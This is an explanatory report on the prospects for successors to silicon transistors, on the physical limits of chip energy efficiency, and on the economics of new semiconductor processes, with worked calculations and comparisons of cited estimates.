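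Only the best tunnelling transistor beat high-performance silicon in the last column. Its adder was 64% slower than the silicon one but used 76% less energy. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through a thin energy barrier instead of over it, and the gate controls whether the other side has states for them to enter. This can get around the 60-millivolt limit on how sharply a transistor switches, so the transistor can run on a lower voltage.

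The tunnelling transistor's twofold lead is uncertain. Nikonov and Young expected their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two at best, and they assumed that every device would work as intended. They also chose the 10-watt limit somewhat arbitrarily. At 50 watts, silicon would have done more than twice as many additions as the tunnelling transistor.

It has been hard to make tunnelling transistors that carry enough current. In 2024, a group at MIT made some from vertical wires 6 nanometres wide, which switched more sharply than silicon transistors can and carried far more current than similar devices. But a difference of one nanometre in the width of a wire can change how it behaves, so making billions of them alike would be very hard.

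Magnetic devices store a bit as the direction of a tiny magnet, which holds the bit without power. Flipping the magnet takes about 300 picoseconds in the better designs, while a silicon transistor switches in a quarter of a picosecond. The spin-wave adder matches silicon's total throughput for the same chip area only because it is 30 times smaller. Companies already sell magnetic memory chips, but nobody has built a large processor from magnetic logic.

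Later comparisons revised the details but largely kept the ranking. In *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits*, Nikonov and Young (2015) again found that tunnelling transistors were the leading low-power option. In *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*, Pan and Naeemi (2017) found that magnetic devices did much better in a circuit modelled on neurons, where one magnet could add up signals, a task that would otherwise need an amplifier.

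Pan and Naeemi also cite findings that wires account for more than half of a processor's delay and switching energy. If so, even a switch with no delay would make the processor less than twice as fast, unless it also drove the wires faster.

*Can Beyond-CMOS Devices Illuminate Dark Silicon?* extends the comparison to whole processors with many cores. With a limit of 125 watts, a processor built with the best tunnelling transistor was less than twice as fast as a silicon one, but it used about 30 watts instead of 120. With a limit of 5 watts, it was about 2.5 times as fast as one built with low-voltage silicon. The tunnelling transistor therefore mainly saves electricity, which costs the owner of an AI chip much less than the chip itself. It might be more valuable in stacked processors, where heat is the main obstacle.

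### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. It carries current easily and is thin enough for a gate to control well. In 2019, a team from MIT and the company Analog Devices built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, according to Physics World. It runs standard instructions, so programmers would not have to start again.

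In July 2024, Peking University's *China makes breakthrough in next-generation carbon nanotube chips* announced the first nanotube chip designed for AI calculations. The chip has 3,000 transistors and uses 295 microwatts, according to Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists*. It recognised handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy. The researchers' simulation of a more advanced chip reached a trillion operations per second per watt, a figure Live Science attributes to the chip they actually built.

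The main obstacle is that some nanotubes behave like metal wires, which a gate can't turn off. Researchers at Peking University have made wafers on which 99.9999% of the tubes are semiconducting, with about 300 tubes per micrometre. A transistor 100 nanometres wide would contain 30 tubes, so a chip with 10 billion such transistors would contain 300 billion, of which 300,000 would be metallic. Circuit designers can work around some metallic tubes, as the MIT team did, but each one still wastes power.

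In the same Peking University work, the gates were 175 nanometres apart, a spacing that suits the 90nm node silicon reached more than twenty years ago. Researchers there have since stacked nanotube transistors on top of one another. TrendForce reports that they built the first ring oscillator of this type, a test circuit with five inverters in a loop, which needs only ten transistors.

### Atom-thin materials

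A transistor's channel must get thinner as it gets shorter, or the gate loses control of it. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that channels less than 10 nanometres long would need silicon so thin that electrons no longer move through it easily. Materials such as molybdenum disulphide form layers only 0.7 nanometres thick, and electrons should still move through them fairly well. In August 2026, Evertiq's *Ny studie* reported that researchers at Chalmers and Stanford had shown that transistors made from such materials can be made very small without performing worse.

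The largest circuits made from atom-thin materials still have few transistors. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025) describes WUJI, a processor with 5,900 transistors made from one such material. The previous record was 115, which South China Morning Post dates to 2017. The record grew 51-fold in eight years, but a leading AI chip has tens of millions of times as many transistors as WUJI.

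In June 2026, imec announced that it had worked with TSMC and ASML, which makes lithography machines, to build atom-thin transistors on the 300-millimetre wafers that chip factories use. The gates were 50 nanometres apart, about the same as in today's most advanced chips. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports that the team made both types of transistor that CMOS needs, using molybdenum disulphide for one and a tungsten compound for the other.

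*Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the team used standard production tools and that 94% of the devices worked. This is good for an experiment but far too low for a processor. If each transistor has a 94% chance of working, a circuit of 100 transistors has a 0.2% chance of being free of faults. The transistor failure rate would have to fall about a billionfold before half of all chips with 10 billion transistors worked.

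imec's roadmap article lists several reasons why this will be difficult:

- The best layers grow at around 1,000°C, often on sapphire, and the factory then has to move them to the chip without tearing them.
- Their surfaces have few loose chemical bonds, so the gate's insulator does not stick to them as it does to silicon.
- Firing impurity atoms into silicon tunes its conductivity, but the same treatment badly damages a layer this thin.
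- Metal contacts to the layers have too much resistance.

imec plans to start with easier jobs, such as the switches that cut power to idle parts of a chip. These can be larger and slower than the transistors that do the calculating. CMOS also spent decades in watches and calculators before it took over large computers, so this is a sensible route, but it could be a long one.

### Superconducting switches

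Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance, and their switches, called Josephson junctions, use very little energy. In 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions. They estimated that the technology could be about 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary chips, after counting the power used for cooling.

Cooling superconducting circuits takes a lot of energy. Even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin would need about 70 joules to remove one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin ((300 − 4.2) / 4.2), and real ones need several hundred. The circuits' junctions are also much larger than transistors, and dense superconducting memory is still lacking, which was one of the problems that led IBM to end its project in 1983. Large data centres could afford the refrigerators, but small devices could not use them.

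In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, Aimone (2017) doubts that nanotubes or superconductors could support long-term scaling, because their theoretical limits are only slightly better than silicon's. If so, a successor to silicon might bring one large improvement without restoring the old rate of growth.

### Analog calculation inside memory

Analog chips avoid moving parameters from memory to arithmetic circuits by calculating where the parameters are stored. Each memory cell holds a parameter as a conductance G, which determines how easily current flows through it. If the chip applies a voltage V to the cell, the current is G × V. Currents from cells on the same wire add up:

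I = G1 × V1 + G2 × V2 + G3 × V3 + …

This is the sum of products that neural networks need, and a grid of cells calculates many such sums at once.

Precision is difficult to achieve because electrical noise disturbs the currents and the stored values drift over time. Where heat is the main source of noise, each extra bit of precision roughly quadruples the energy needed, while a digital multiplier needs only about 27% more energy to go from 8 bits to 9. Converting the results to digital form takes additional energy.

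In 2023, IBM demonstrated an analog chip with 35 million memory cells that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's small digital test chip reaches nearly 100 trillion at its most efficient setting, though it uses a newer manufacturing process and 4-bit numbers. IBM needed five of its chips to hold a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 11,000 chips.

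### Computing with light

Chips can also use light to multiply and add. A chip can encode a number in the brightness of a beam, multiply it by a second number by letting through that fraction of the light, and combine several beams to add the results. The beams produce little heat as they travel and can carry many signals at once.

In April 2025, Lightmatter described a light-based processor that ran standard AI models for language and image recognition. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. Nvidia's H100, an older and purely electronic chip, performs about 15 times as many on about nine times the power, so it is still more efficient.

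Light-based processors have to convert electrical data into light and back, which uses much of the energy they save. Their components also have to be large, because the light has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, over 20 times the distance between neighbouring gates on a modern chip. Since beams of light hardly affect one another, electronic circuits still have to handle memory and most logic. Light is more useful for carrying data between chips, and companies already use it for this.

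### Brain-inspired and thermodynamic computing

Most chips calculate on a fixed clock, whether or not the data has changed. Brain-inspired chips have circuits that act like neurons, sending a signal only when their input reaches a threshold. If only 5% of the neurons are active at a time, the chip can skip most of the work. These chips also keep memory close to each neuron.

Intel's brain-inspired Hala Point system, announced in 2024, simulates up to 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips and uses at most 2,600 watts. But today's leading AI models keep most of their values active during large matrix calculations, which leaves little computation for such a system to skip. Aimone expects brain-inspired designs to offer limited gains on particular tasks, and asks whether these gains might be a "one-off". He hopes discoveries about the brain will keep producing better algorithms, such as ones that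 learn from less data. Those algorithms would make computers more useful without giving buyers more operations per dollar.

Thermodynamic computing uses the random electrical fluctuations that other chips suppress. A group of connected circuits can settle into different patterns, each with an energy E. If noise keeps disturbing the circuits, they visit each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E/k_BT), so low-energy patterns appear most often. A programmer sets the connections so that the low-energy patterns represent good answers. The machine then produces random samples directly, without the calculations an ordinary computer needs.

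In October 2025, the company Extropic estimated from a model of a future chip that its design could generate small images of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. The images were far simpler than those people now make with AI. Conte and colleagues expect thermodynamic computers, at least initially, to open up new uses more than replace conventional machines. A conventional computer would still control them, and every level of hardware and software would probably need to change.

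### Why quantum computers are not general substitutes

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing 50 qubits takes 2^50 numbers, or about a quadrillion, and one operation can change all of them. Reading the qubits gives only 50 ordinary bits, so the operation does not amount to a quadrillion useful calculations.

A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel each other out, as waves can, so that measuring the result probably gives the right one. This works well for problems with a suitable pattern. Factoring a large number, for example, depends on finding a hidden repetition, which a quantum computer can do exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. Quantum computers can also be well suited to simulating molecules, because molecules follow the same quantum rules.

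Most problems have no pattern of this kind. To find one item among N by checking, an ordinary computer needs up to about N checks and a quantum computer about √N. Suppose an AI chip makes 10^12 checks a second. A quantum computer is much slower at each step, because it has to correct errors constantly, so suppose it makes 100. The two take equally long when

N / 10^12 = √N / 100

which gives N = 10^20 and a running time of 10^8 seconds, or about three years. For any shorter search, the ordinary chip wins. Quantum computers are also poorly suited to large amounts of ordinary data, since loading the data can take longer than the calculation.

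In October 2025, Google reported that its Willow quantum chip had run a physics calculation 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer could. Errors remain the main obstacle to wider use. In an earlier experiment, Google needed 101 physical qubits to make one error-corrected qubit that stored information more reliably than a single physical qubit. IBM plans to build a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits by 2029. Even if IBM succeeds, the machine would work alongside ordinary processors and take over only a few of their tasks.

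### Software and algorithms built for today's chips

Good hardware can fail for lack of suitable software. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often succeed because they fit the available computers, not because they are better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix calculations. Special chips for neural networks had too few customers to pay for their development. Progress came when researchers began using GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

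Neural networks now have the advantage because chipmakers optimise for the matrix calculations that AI developers use, and developers choose methods that those chips run quickly. Hooker describes capsule networks, a different design for computer vision, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A new kind of computer that suited capsule networks would have few programs to run and few customers.

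New kinds of chips also start with less optimized software. Suppose a new chip has ten times the peak speed of a GPU for the same price. If programs reach 50% of the GPU's peak but only 10% of the new chip's, they run only twice as fast on it. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and GPUs keep improving in the meantime.

This lock-in is weaker for a device that only replaces the transistor, since the programs stay the same. Engineers would still need new design tools, and imec estimated in 2011 that these take three times as long to develop as the technology itself. Because so much spending is concentrated on AI, a new chip that does matrix calculations much more cheaply could also succeed with a few very large customers who write their own software, as Google did for its TPUs.

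### How long it takes to reach the factory

Past changes to silicon chips took decades to go from a working laboratory version to volume production.

| Technology | First laboratory demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Fin-shaped transistor | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| Vertical flash memory | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |

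Manufacturers had little need for fins or enclosing gates while flat transistors were still improving, so the long waits for them do not show that development must take decades. Vertical flash developed much faster once flat cells were close to their limit, as the replacement argument predicts, but it used familiar materials and larger cells than the flash it replaced. Extreme ultraviolet lithography was late even though the industry badly wanted it, because the light source and mirrors were so hard to build.

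Researchers made the first nanotube transistors in the late 1990s and the first good transistors from a single layer of molybdenum disulphide in 2011. The molybdenum disulphide transistors would reach volume production in 2034 if they took as long to develop as fin transistors, or in 2045 if they took as long as gate-all-around transistors. Tom's Hardware notes that more than a decade of laboratory demonstrations had relied on small wafers and fragile methods unsuited to mass production.

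Industry plans point towards the later date for processors. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Tom's Hardware) reports that imec expects stacked silicon transistors from about 2033. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious) places atom-thin channels last, around 2041. Wccftech published a version of the roadmap that puts them at 2046.

Silicon will also have improved by then. The cell dimensions in imec's roadmap imply that by 2035 or 2036 a given area will hold about 2.4 times as much logic as it does at 2nm. IBM, which presented its own stacked transistors in June 2026, expects scaling to continue for at least another decade (Chen 2026, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*).

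Atom-thin materials have the best chance of entering mass production by the mid-2030s, but probably as power switches or in memory, while logic circuits would still use silicon. Carbon nanotubes could be ready that soon only if their purity and density improved much faster than they have so far. Light-based, analog and quantum machines may find buyers earlier, because they can be useful without replacing the transistor. None looks likely to replace silicon transistors in general-purpose computing within ten years.

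## How much room physics leaves

No successor to the silicon transistor is likely soon, so it matters how much further silicon can improve. The most careful estimate suggests that chips could become a few hundred times as energy-efficient as they are today, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing, but its share will grow if hardware prices fall faster than energy efficiency improves.

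### The Landauer limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must give off heat. The simplest example is a box containing a single gas molecule, which stores a 0 when the molecule is in the left half and a 1 when it is in the right. Erasing the bit means moving the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. You can do this by slowly pushing a piston from the right-hand end to the middle.

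In a box of volume v, the molecule pushes back with an average pressure of k_B × T / v. Halving the volume therefore takes work of

∫ (k_B × T / v) dv = k_B × T × ln 2

If the temperature stays constant, the molecule ends with the same energy it started with, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, the heat comes to 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Even a better device must release at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat to erase a bit. Erasing a bit halves the number of states the device could be in, which lowers its entropy by k_B × ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which requires that much heat. Some critics consider arguments of this kind circular, but experiments agree with the result. In 2016, researchers flipped a tiny magnetic bit using about 4.2 × 10^−21 joules, less than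 50% above the limit.

Real chips use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Nvidia gives the peak speed of its new Rubin chip as 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, without counting skipped zeros. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the chip's power rating at 2,300 watts. At that speed and power, each operation uses 6.6 × 10^−14 joules, or 23 million times that limit.

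This ratio greatly overstates the room for improvement, because the limit applies to one bit and an arithmetic operation involves many. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch during a typical operation. Many of its logic gates also lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 is not enough to determine the inputs.

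Bits also have to be reliable. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/k_BT). If E equals the Landauer limit, that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. A chip with 10 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, needs a barrier of about 60 k_BT, or 87 times the Landauer limit, to average one error every four months. Thirty switches at this energy use 7.5 × 10^−18 joules, so the room for improvement falls from 23 million-fold to about 9,000-fold, before counting the energy used by the wires.

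### A bound for silicon chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, include the wires. They write the energy of one 4-bit operation as

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is for switching transistors and the second for charging the wires between them. Each quantity has a wide range of plausible values at the limit:

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Today |
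|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | At least 10^−16 joules per logic gate |
| N, switches per operation, each charging one wire | 30 to 3,000 | Depends on the chip |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads | 2 × 10^−10 farads |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts |

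If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, both terms are about 5 × 10^−17 joules, so making transistors perfectly efficient would save only about half the energy. Wires are hard to improve, and their capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and the best insulating materials tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing.

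Lowering the voltage would help most, because the energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. In circuits that engineers have studied, energy use was lowest at around 200 millivolts. Below that, the circuits ran so slowly that leakage used more energy than the lower voltage saved.

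Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. (The range they print for the wiring term fails to square the voltage, but their central estimate is too high to contain the same mistake.) They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100.

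The estimate understates the energy needed for memory, because it includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Reading one bit from ordinary working memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit number takes about 300 times as much energy as one of Rubin's operations. A chip can approach the limit only if it uses each number many times after fetching it. The estimate also leaves out speed and cost, and a chip running at 0.1 or 0.2 volts would be very slow.

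### Newer chips and the efficiency trend

Chips released since 2023 are still far from this bound. The table shows trillions of operations per joule, calculated by dividing each chip's peak speed, without skipping zeros, by its power rating. The B300 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

| Format | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
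| 8-bit | 2.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 4-bit | – | 11.3 | 15.2 |

Rubin would have to become about 310 times as efficient at 4 bits to reach the central estimate. That is more than the 207-fold gap for the older H100, because shortening numbers has saved less energy than Ho and colleagues assumed. They assumed that going from 16 bits to 4 would allow 16 times as many operations per joule, but on Rubin it allows only about nine times as many. Nvidia's experimental chip does nearly 100 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which is within a factor of 50 of the estimate, but it achieves this by running slowly.

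At 16 bits, efficiency has improved by only about 5% a year since the H100. Rubin falls short of the 2.1 trillion operations per joule that Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives for a chip made by Meta. These figures may understate progress, because a chip built mainly for 4-bit work might use less than its rated power on 16-bit work. At 8 bits, efficiency improved by 28% a year from the H100 to Rubin.

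Longer series mostly show growth of between 25% and 40% a year:

| Series | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1946–2000 | 59% | 1.5 years |
| Computers, after 2000 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Machine-learning GPUs, 2023 estimate | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Leading AI chips, 2024 estimate | 40% | 2 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2025 estimate | 34% | 2.4 years |

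The first two rows are older estimates cited by Ho and colleagues, and the third is from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. The supercomputer figure is from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and covers whole systems. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave a rate of roughly 40% a year for AI hardware, but judging by the 16-bit figures for Nvidia's recent chips, that rate now seems to depend on using shorter number formats.

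If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, Rubin's successors would reach the central estimate of the physical limit in about 17 years, or in 12 to 22 years if the estimate is off by a factor of five. At 28% a year, they would take about 23 years. TSMC's longest-range target implies that better manufacturing alone will improve efficiency by about 18% a year, and at that rate they would take 35 years. Energy efficiency is therefore unlikely to reach a physical limit before the late 2030s, although further gains may become too expensive well before then.

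### A forecast that shrinking ends around 2030

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected GPUs to stop getting faster much sooner. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, they fitted a simple formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log10(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size)

Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 89% faster, measured in 32-bit operations per second. Halving the process size, which is the node label in nanometres, makes it another 32% faster. Historically, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and the process size halved every 4.8 years.

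One forecast extends the trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reaches a limit. In it, transistors stop shrinking at a process size between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is the width of the channel in an experimental transistor, and not much more than the width of a silicon atom. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores become too simple to work well. The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033 respectively. The forecast has processor speed levelling off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

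GPUs reached the bottom of that range before the forecast's earliest date. Epoch AI lists AMD's MI300X, released in 2023, at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 1.3 × 10^14, about twice the speed of the H100 from four years earlier. At that rate, Nvidia's 32-bit speed doubles about every four years. In the forecast, the fastest GPUs double in speed every 2.7 years.

Chipmakers have mostly chosen this slowdown, so it supports the forecast less than it seems to. They now devote much of the chip to circuits that handle shorter numbers, which the forecast leaves out. Over the same four years, the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit calculations quadrupled.

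The predicted dates are also weak because they treat the node label as a real size, and a label can fall below 0.7 nanometres without any part of the transistor getting that small. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defend using the label this way by showing that labels had closely followed the transistor's smallest dimension. But gates at the most advanced nodes are still almost 50 nanometres apart, and imec's roadmap includes a node labelled 0.3 nanometres, less than the width of a silicon atom, by 2038.

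Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also forecast 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, but they seem to have forgotten to divide by the price of the GPU, since a GPU that performs 10^14 operations per second does about 10^22 in three years. At $26,000 each, their final GPUs would perform between 4 × 10^17 and 4 × 10^18 operations per dollar, only 1.5 to 15 times as many as an H100 at 32 bits.

### Reversible computing

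The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. Such a computer would need reversible logic gates, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. One kind takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, which stay unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

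Keeping every input soon fills the memory with intermediate results. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing them. The computer runs the program, copies the answer into blank memory, and runs the program backwards until everything else is as it was at the start. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this "uncomputation" doubles the running time, though Bennett showed in 1989 that using a little more memory could make it much faster.

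Reversible logic saves little if the circuits waste energy in other ways, and in today's chips nearly all the waste has nothing to do with the Landauer limit. An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it straight to the power supply. If the wire has capacitance C and the supply voltage is V, this turns C × V² / 2 into heat, and emptying the wire loses the same amount again. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually instead. If charging takes a time t through a resistance R, the current is C × V / t and the heat is

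(C × V / t)² × R × t = (R × C / t) × C × V²

Taking twice as long to charge a circuit halves the energy lost, and the chip can later recover and reuse most of the charge. But slower circuits do less work per second, so the buyer needs more silicon, and the extra silicon currently costs much more than the electricity saved.

A group at MIT built prototype chips of this kind in the 1990s, and the British start-up Vaire Computing is now trying to turn the idea into a product. Its first test chip, made on a 22nm process, combined a resonator, which supplies a smoothly rising and falling voltage, with simple circuits for adding numbers and moving bits along. Vaire's chief technology officer told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized" and would concentrate on the logic in the second chip.

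Kahn's *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* reported in May 2025 that initial tests showed a 50% energy saving. In an August test described in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation. A 30% saving makes a chip about 1.4 times as efficient, roughly the improvement ordinary AI chips have made each year.

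FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, and reports that Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. The prototypes show that chips can reuse some of their energy, but nobody has yet shown that a reversible processor can compete on speed and cost.

### When electricity starts to limit price-performance

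A 700-watt chip that runs continuously for five years uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity costs about $2,450, compared with $26,000 for the chip. If hardware cost per operation kept halving while energy efficiency stayed the same, the two costs would be equal after about 3.4 halvings. This would take about six years at 49% a year, Epoch AI's rate for price-performance. Hardware cost per operation would have fallen by a factor of 10.6, but total cost per operation would have fallen by a factor of only 5.8. Even free hardware could not reduce the total by more than a factor of 11.6.

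Improving efficiency delays this considerably. If efficiency grows by a fraction e each year, the two costs become equal after

ln(26,000 / 2,450) / ln(1.49 / (1 + e)) years

| Growth in energy efficiency | Years until electricity costs as much as hardware |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 18% a year | 10 |
| 28% a year | 16 |
| 40% a year | 38 |

The cost of electricity would match the price of the chip sooner if chips sold for less. Much of the $26,000 is Nvidia's profit, and if competition cut the price to a quarter of that, the two would be equal after only 1.4 halvings. Companies that design their own chips are already closer to that point.

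The example leaves out the rest of the data centre. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that less than half of an AI data centre's electricity goes to the chips. But the other equipment also costs money, so electricity is still a small share of the total cost. SemiAnalysis puts a B300's total power use at 1.9 kilowatts and its cost to the largest cloud companies at $2.26 an hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would be about 7% of that cost. xAI's Colossus supercomputer cost about $7 billion and used about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Five years of electricity at that price would add about 15% to the cost of the hardware.

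Better cooling can reduce a data centre's electricity use only slightly. Nvidia says a data centre full of its Blackwell systems draws 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, compared with 1.1 for their successor, Rubin. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save another 9% of the electricity.

In the long run, the limit on efficiency also limits price. If silicon reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the H100's $2,450 of electricity would fall to about $12. Even with free hardware, 16-bit computing would then be at most about 2,400 times as cheap as on an H100. At 49% growth a year, that gain would take about 20 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a 2020 forecast by Cotra that computing would get about a million times cheaper before its price levelled off. Using fewer bits per number could provide part of the difference, but the rest would probably have to come from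 much cheaper electricity or from chips that reuse their energy.

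## Whether building the next process still pays

Silicon can physically keep improving until at least the late 2030s, but companies will make those improvements only if they expect to profit. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that Moore's law has depended on economic conditions that make it sensible to build factories costing $20 billion. Demand for AI chips currently makes such factories very profitable, but at current prices buyers pay no less per transistor than before.

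### The investment condition

A company has reason to build a new process if the profit it expects, discounted for the wait, is greater than the cost of research and factories:

Σ m_t × q_t / (1 + r)^t > R + F

Here m_t is the expected margin per wafer (price minus running costs) in year t, q_t is the number of wafers sold that year, and r is the yearly return investors require. R is the cost of research, and F is the cost of the factory.

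Suppose research on a new process costs $10 billion and a factory making 600,000 wafers a year costs $30 billion. Each wafer sells for $30,000 and takes $10,000 of materials, labour and electricity to make, so the factory earns $12 billion a year. At a required return of 10%, five years of earnings are worth $45.5 billion at the planned start of production. That is $5.5 billion more than the project costs, so the company goes ahead. If production started three years late, as Intel's 10nm process did, the earnings would be worth only $34.2 billion at the planned start date, which is less than the project's $40 billion cost.

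Suppose buyers pay $18,000 for a wafer from the old process and $30,000 for one from the new process, which fits 1.5 times as many transistors on each wafer. Each transistor then costs 11% more, but buyers may still want the new chips because they are faster or use less power. If each transistor does 20% more work, performance per dollar rises by 8%. At that rate, with a new generation every three years, performance per dollar would take 27 years to double.

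At these costs, a manufacturer could not profitably halve the price of a transistor. It would have to sell the new wafers for $13,500, and five years of earnings would be worth about $8 billion. If density doubled, as it used to, the manufacturer could halve the transistor price while keeping the wafer price at $18,000, but the five years of earnings would still be worth only $18 billion, less than half the project's cost.

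Competition could push the price of a wafer down towards the lowest level at which the project still pays:

| Case | Lowest wafer price that pays | Cost per transistor, compared with the old process |
|---|---|---|
| One factory, used for five years | $27,600 | 2% higher |
| Four factories sharing the research, five years | $24,300 | 10% lower |
| One factory, used for ten years | $20,800 | 23% lower |

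A bigger market spreads the research cost over more wafers, but every additional factory costs another $30 billion. Even with unlimited sales, the lowest price over five years of use would be $23,200 per wafer, which would make a transistor 14% cheaper. Using the factory for longer would lower the price more than a bigger market would, if customers still pay full price in the tenth year.

The replacement argument assumes that the profit motive will keep making computing exponentially cheaper. In this example, the profit motive works as assumed, but transistors still get more expensive.

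### Factory costs and the number of manufacturers

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) puts the cost of a leading-edge factory in 2017 at about $7 billion, and the cost of developing a new generation at roughly the same again. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, now puts advanced factories at $10 to $20 billion and each of the newest lithography machines at more than $400 million.

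These totals are hard to compare because factories differ in size. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the cost of building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month rose from about $16 billion for TSMC's 5nm process to between $28 and $30 billion for 2nm and A16. One reason is that manufacturers used to reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment in the next generation, and can now reuse much less. Transistor density also rose by a factor of about 1.8 between 5nm and 2nm, so factory investment per transistor has stopped falling.

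Bajarin's figures imply growth of about 11% a year, which is also the long-run rate. The full 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* finds that the cost of a leading-edge factory rose 11% a year for 25 years, mostly because of lithography. The rate was 13% if the cost of developing the process is included. Popular versions of the rule have the cost rising faster. Chipmakers joke that it doubles every four years, or 19% a year, and Bell and Gray (1997) said in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* that it doubled every three. Bell and Gray were not worried, because sales volumes were so large that the cost of a transistor kept falling.

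Chip sales then stopped keeping pace with fixed costs. Sales grew by only 5% a year between 1996 and 2016, so fixed costs growing at 13% a year would double relative to sales every nine or ten years. Thompson and Spanuth argue that companies coped by winning the customers of rivals that dropped out. By their count, the number of manufacturers with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16. If the survivors had split the market equally, each one's share would have risen from 4% to 25%, or 14% a year. Together with market growth, that would have been enough to cover the rising costs. Intel had less to gain because it was already dominant, and its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to over 100% in a decade.

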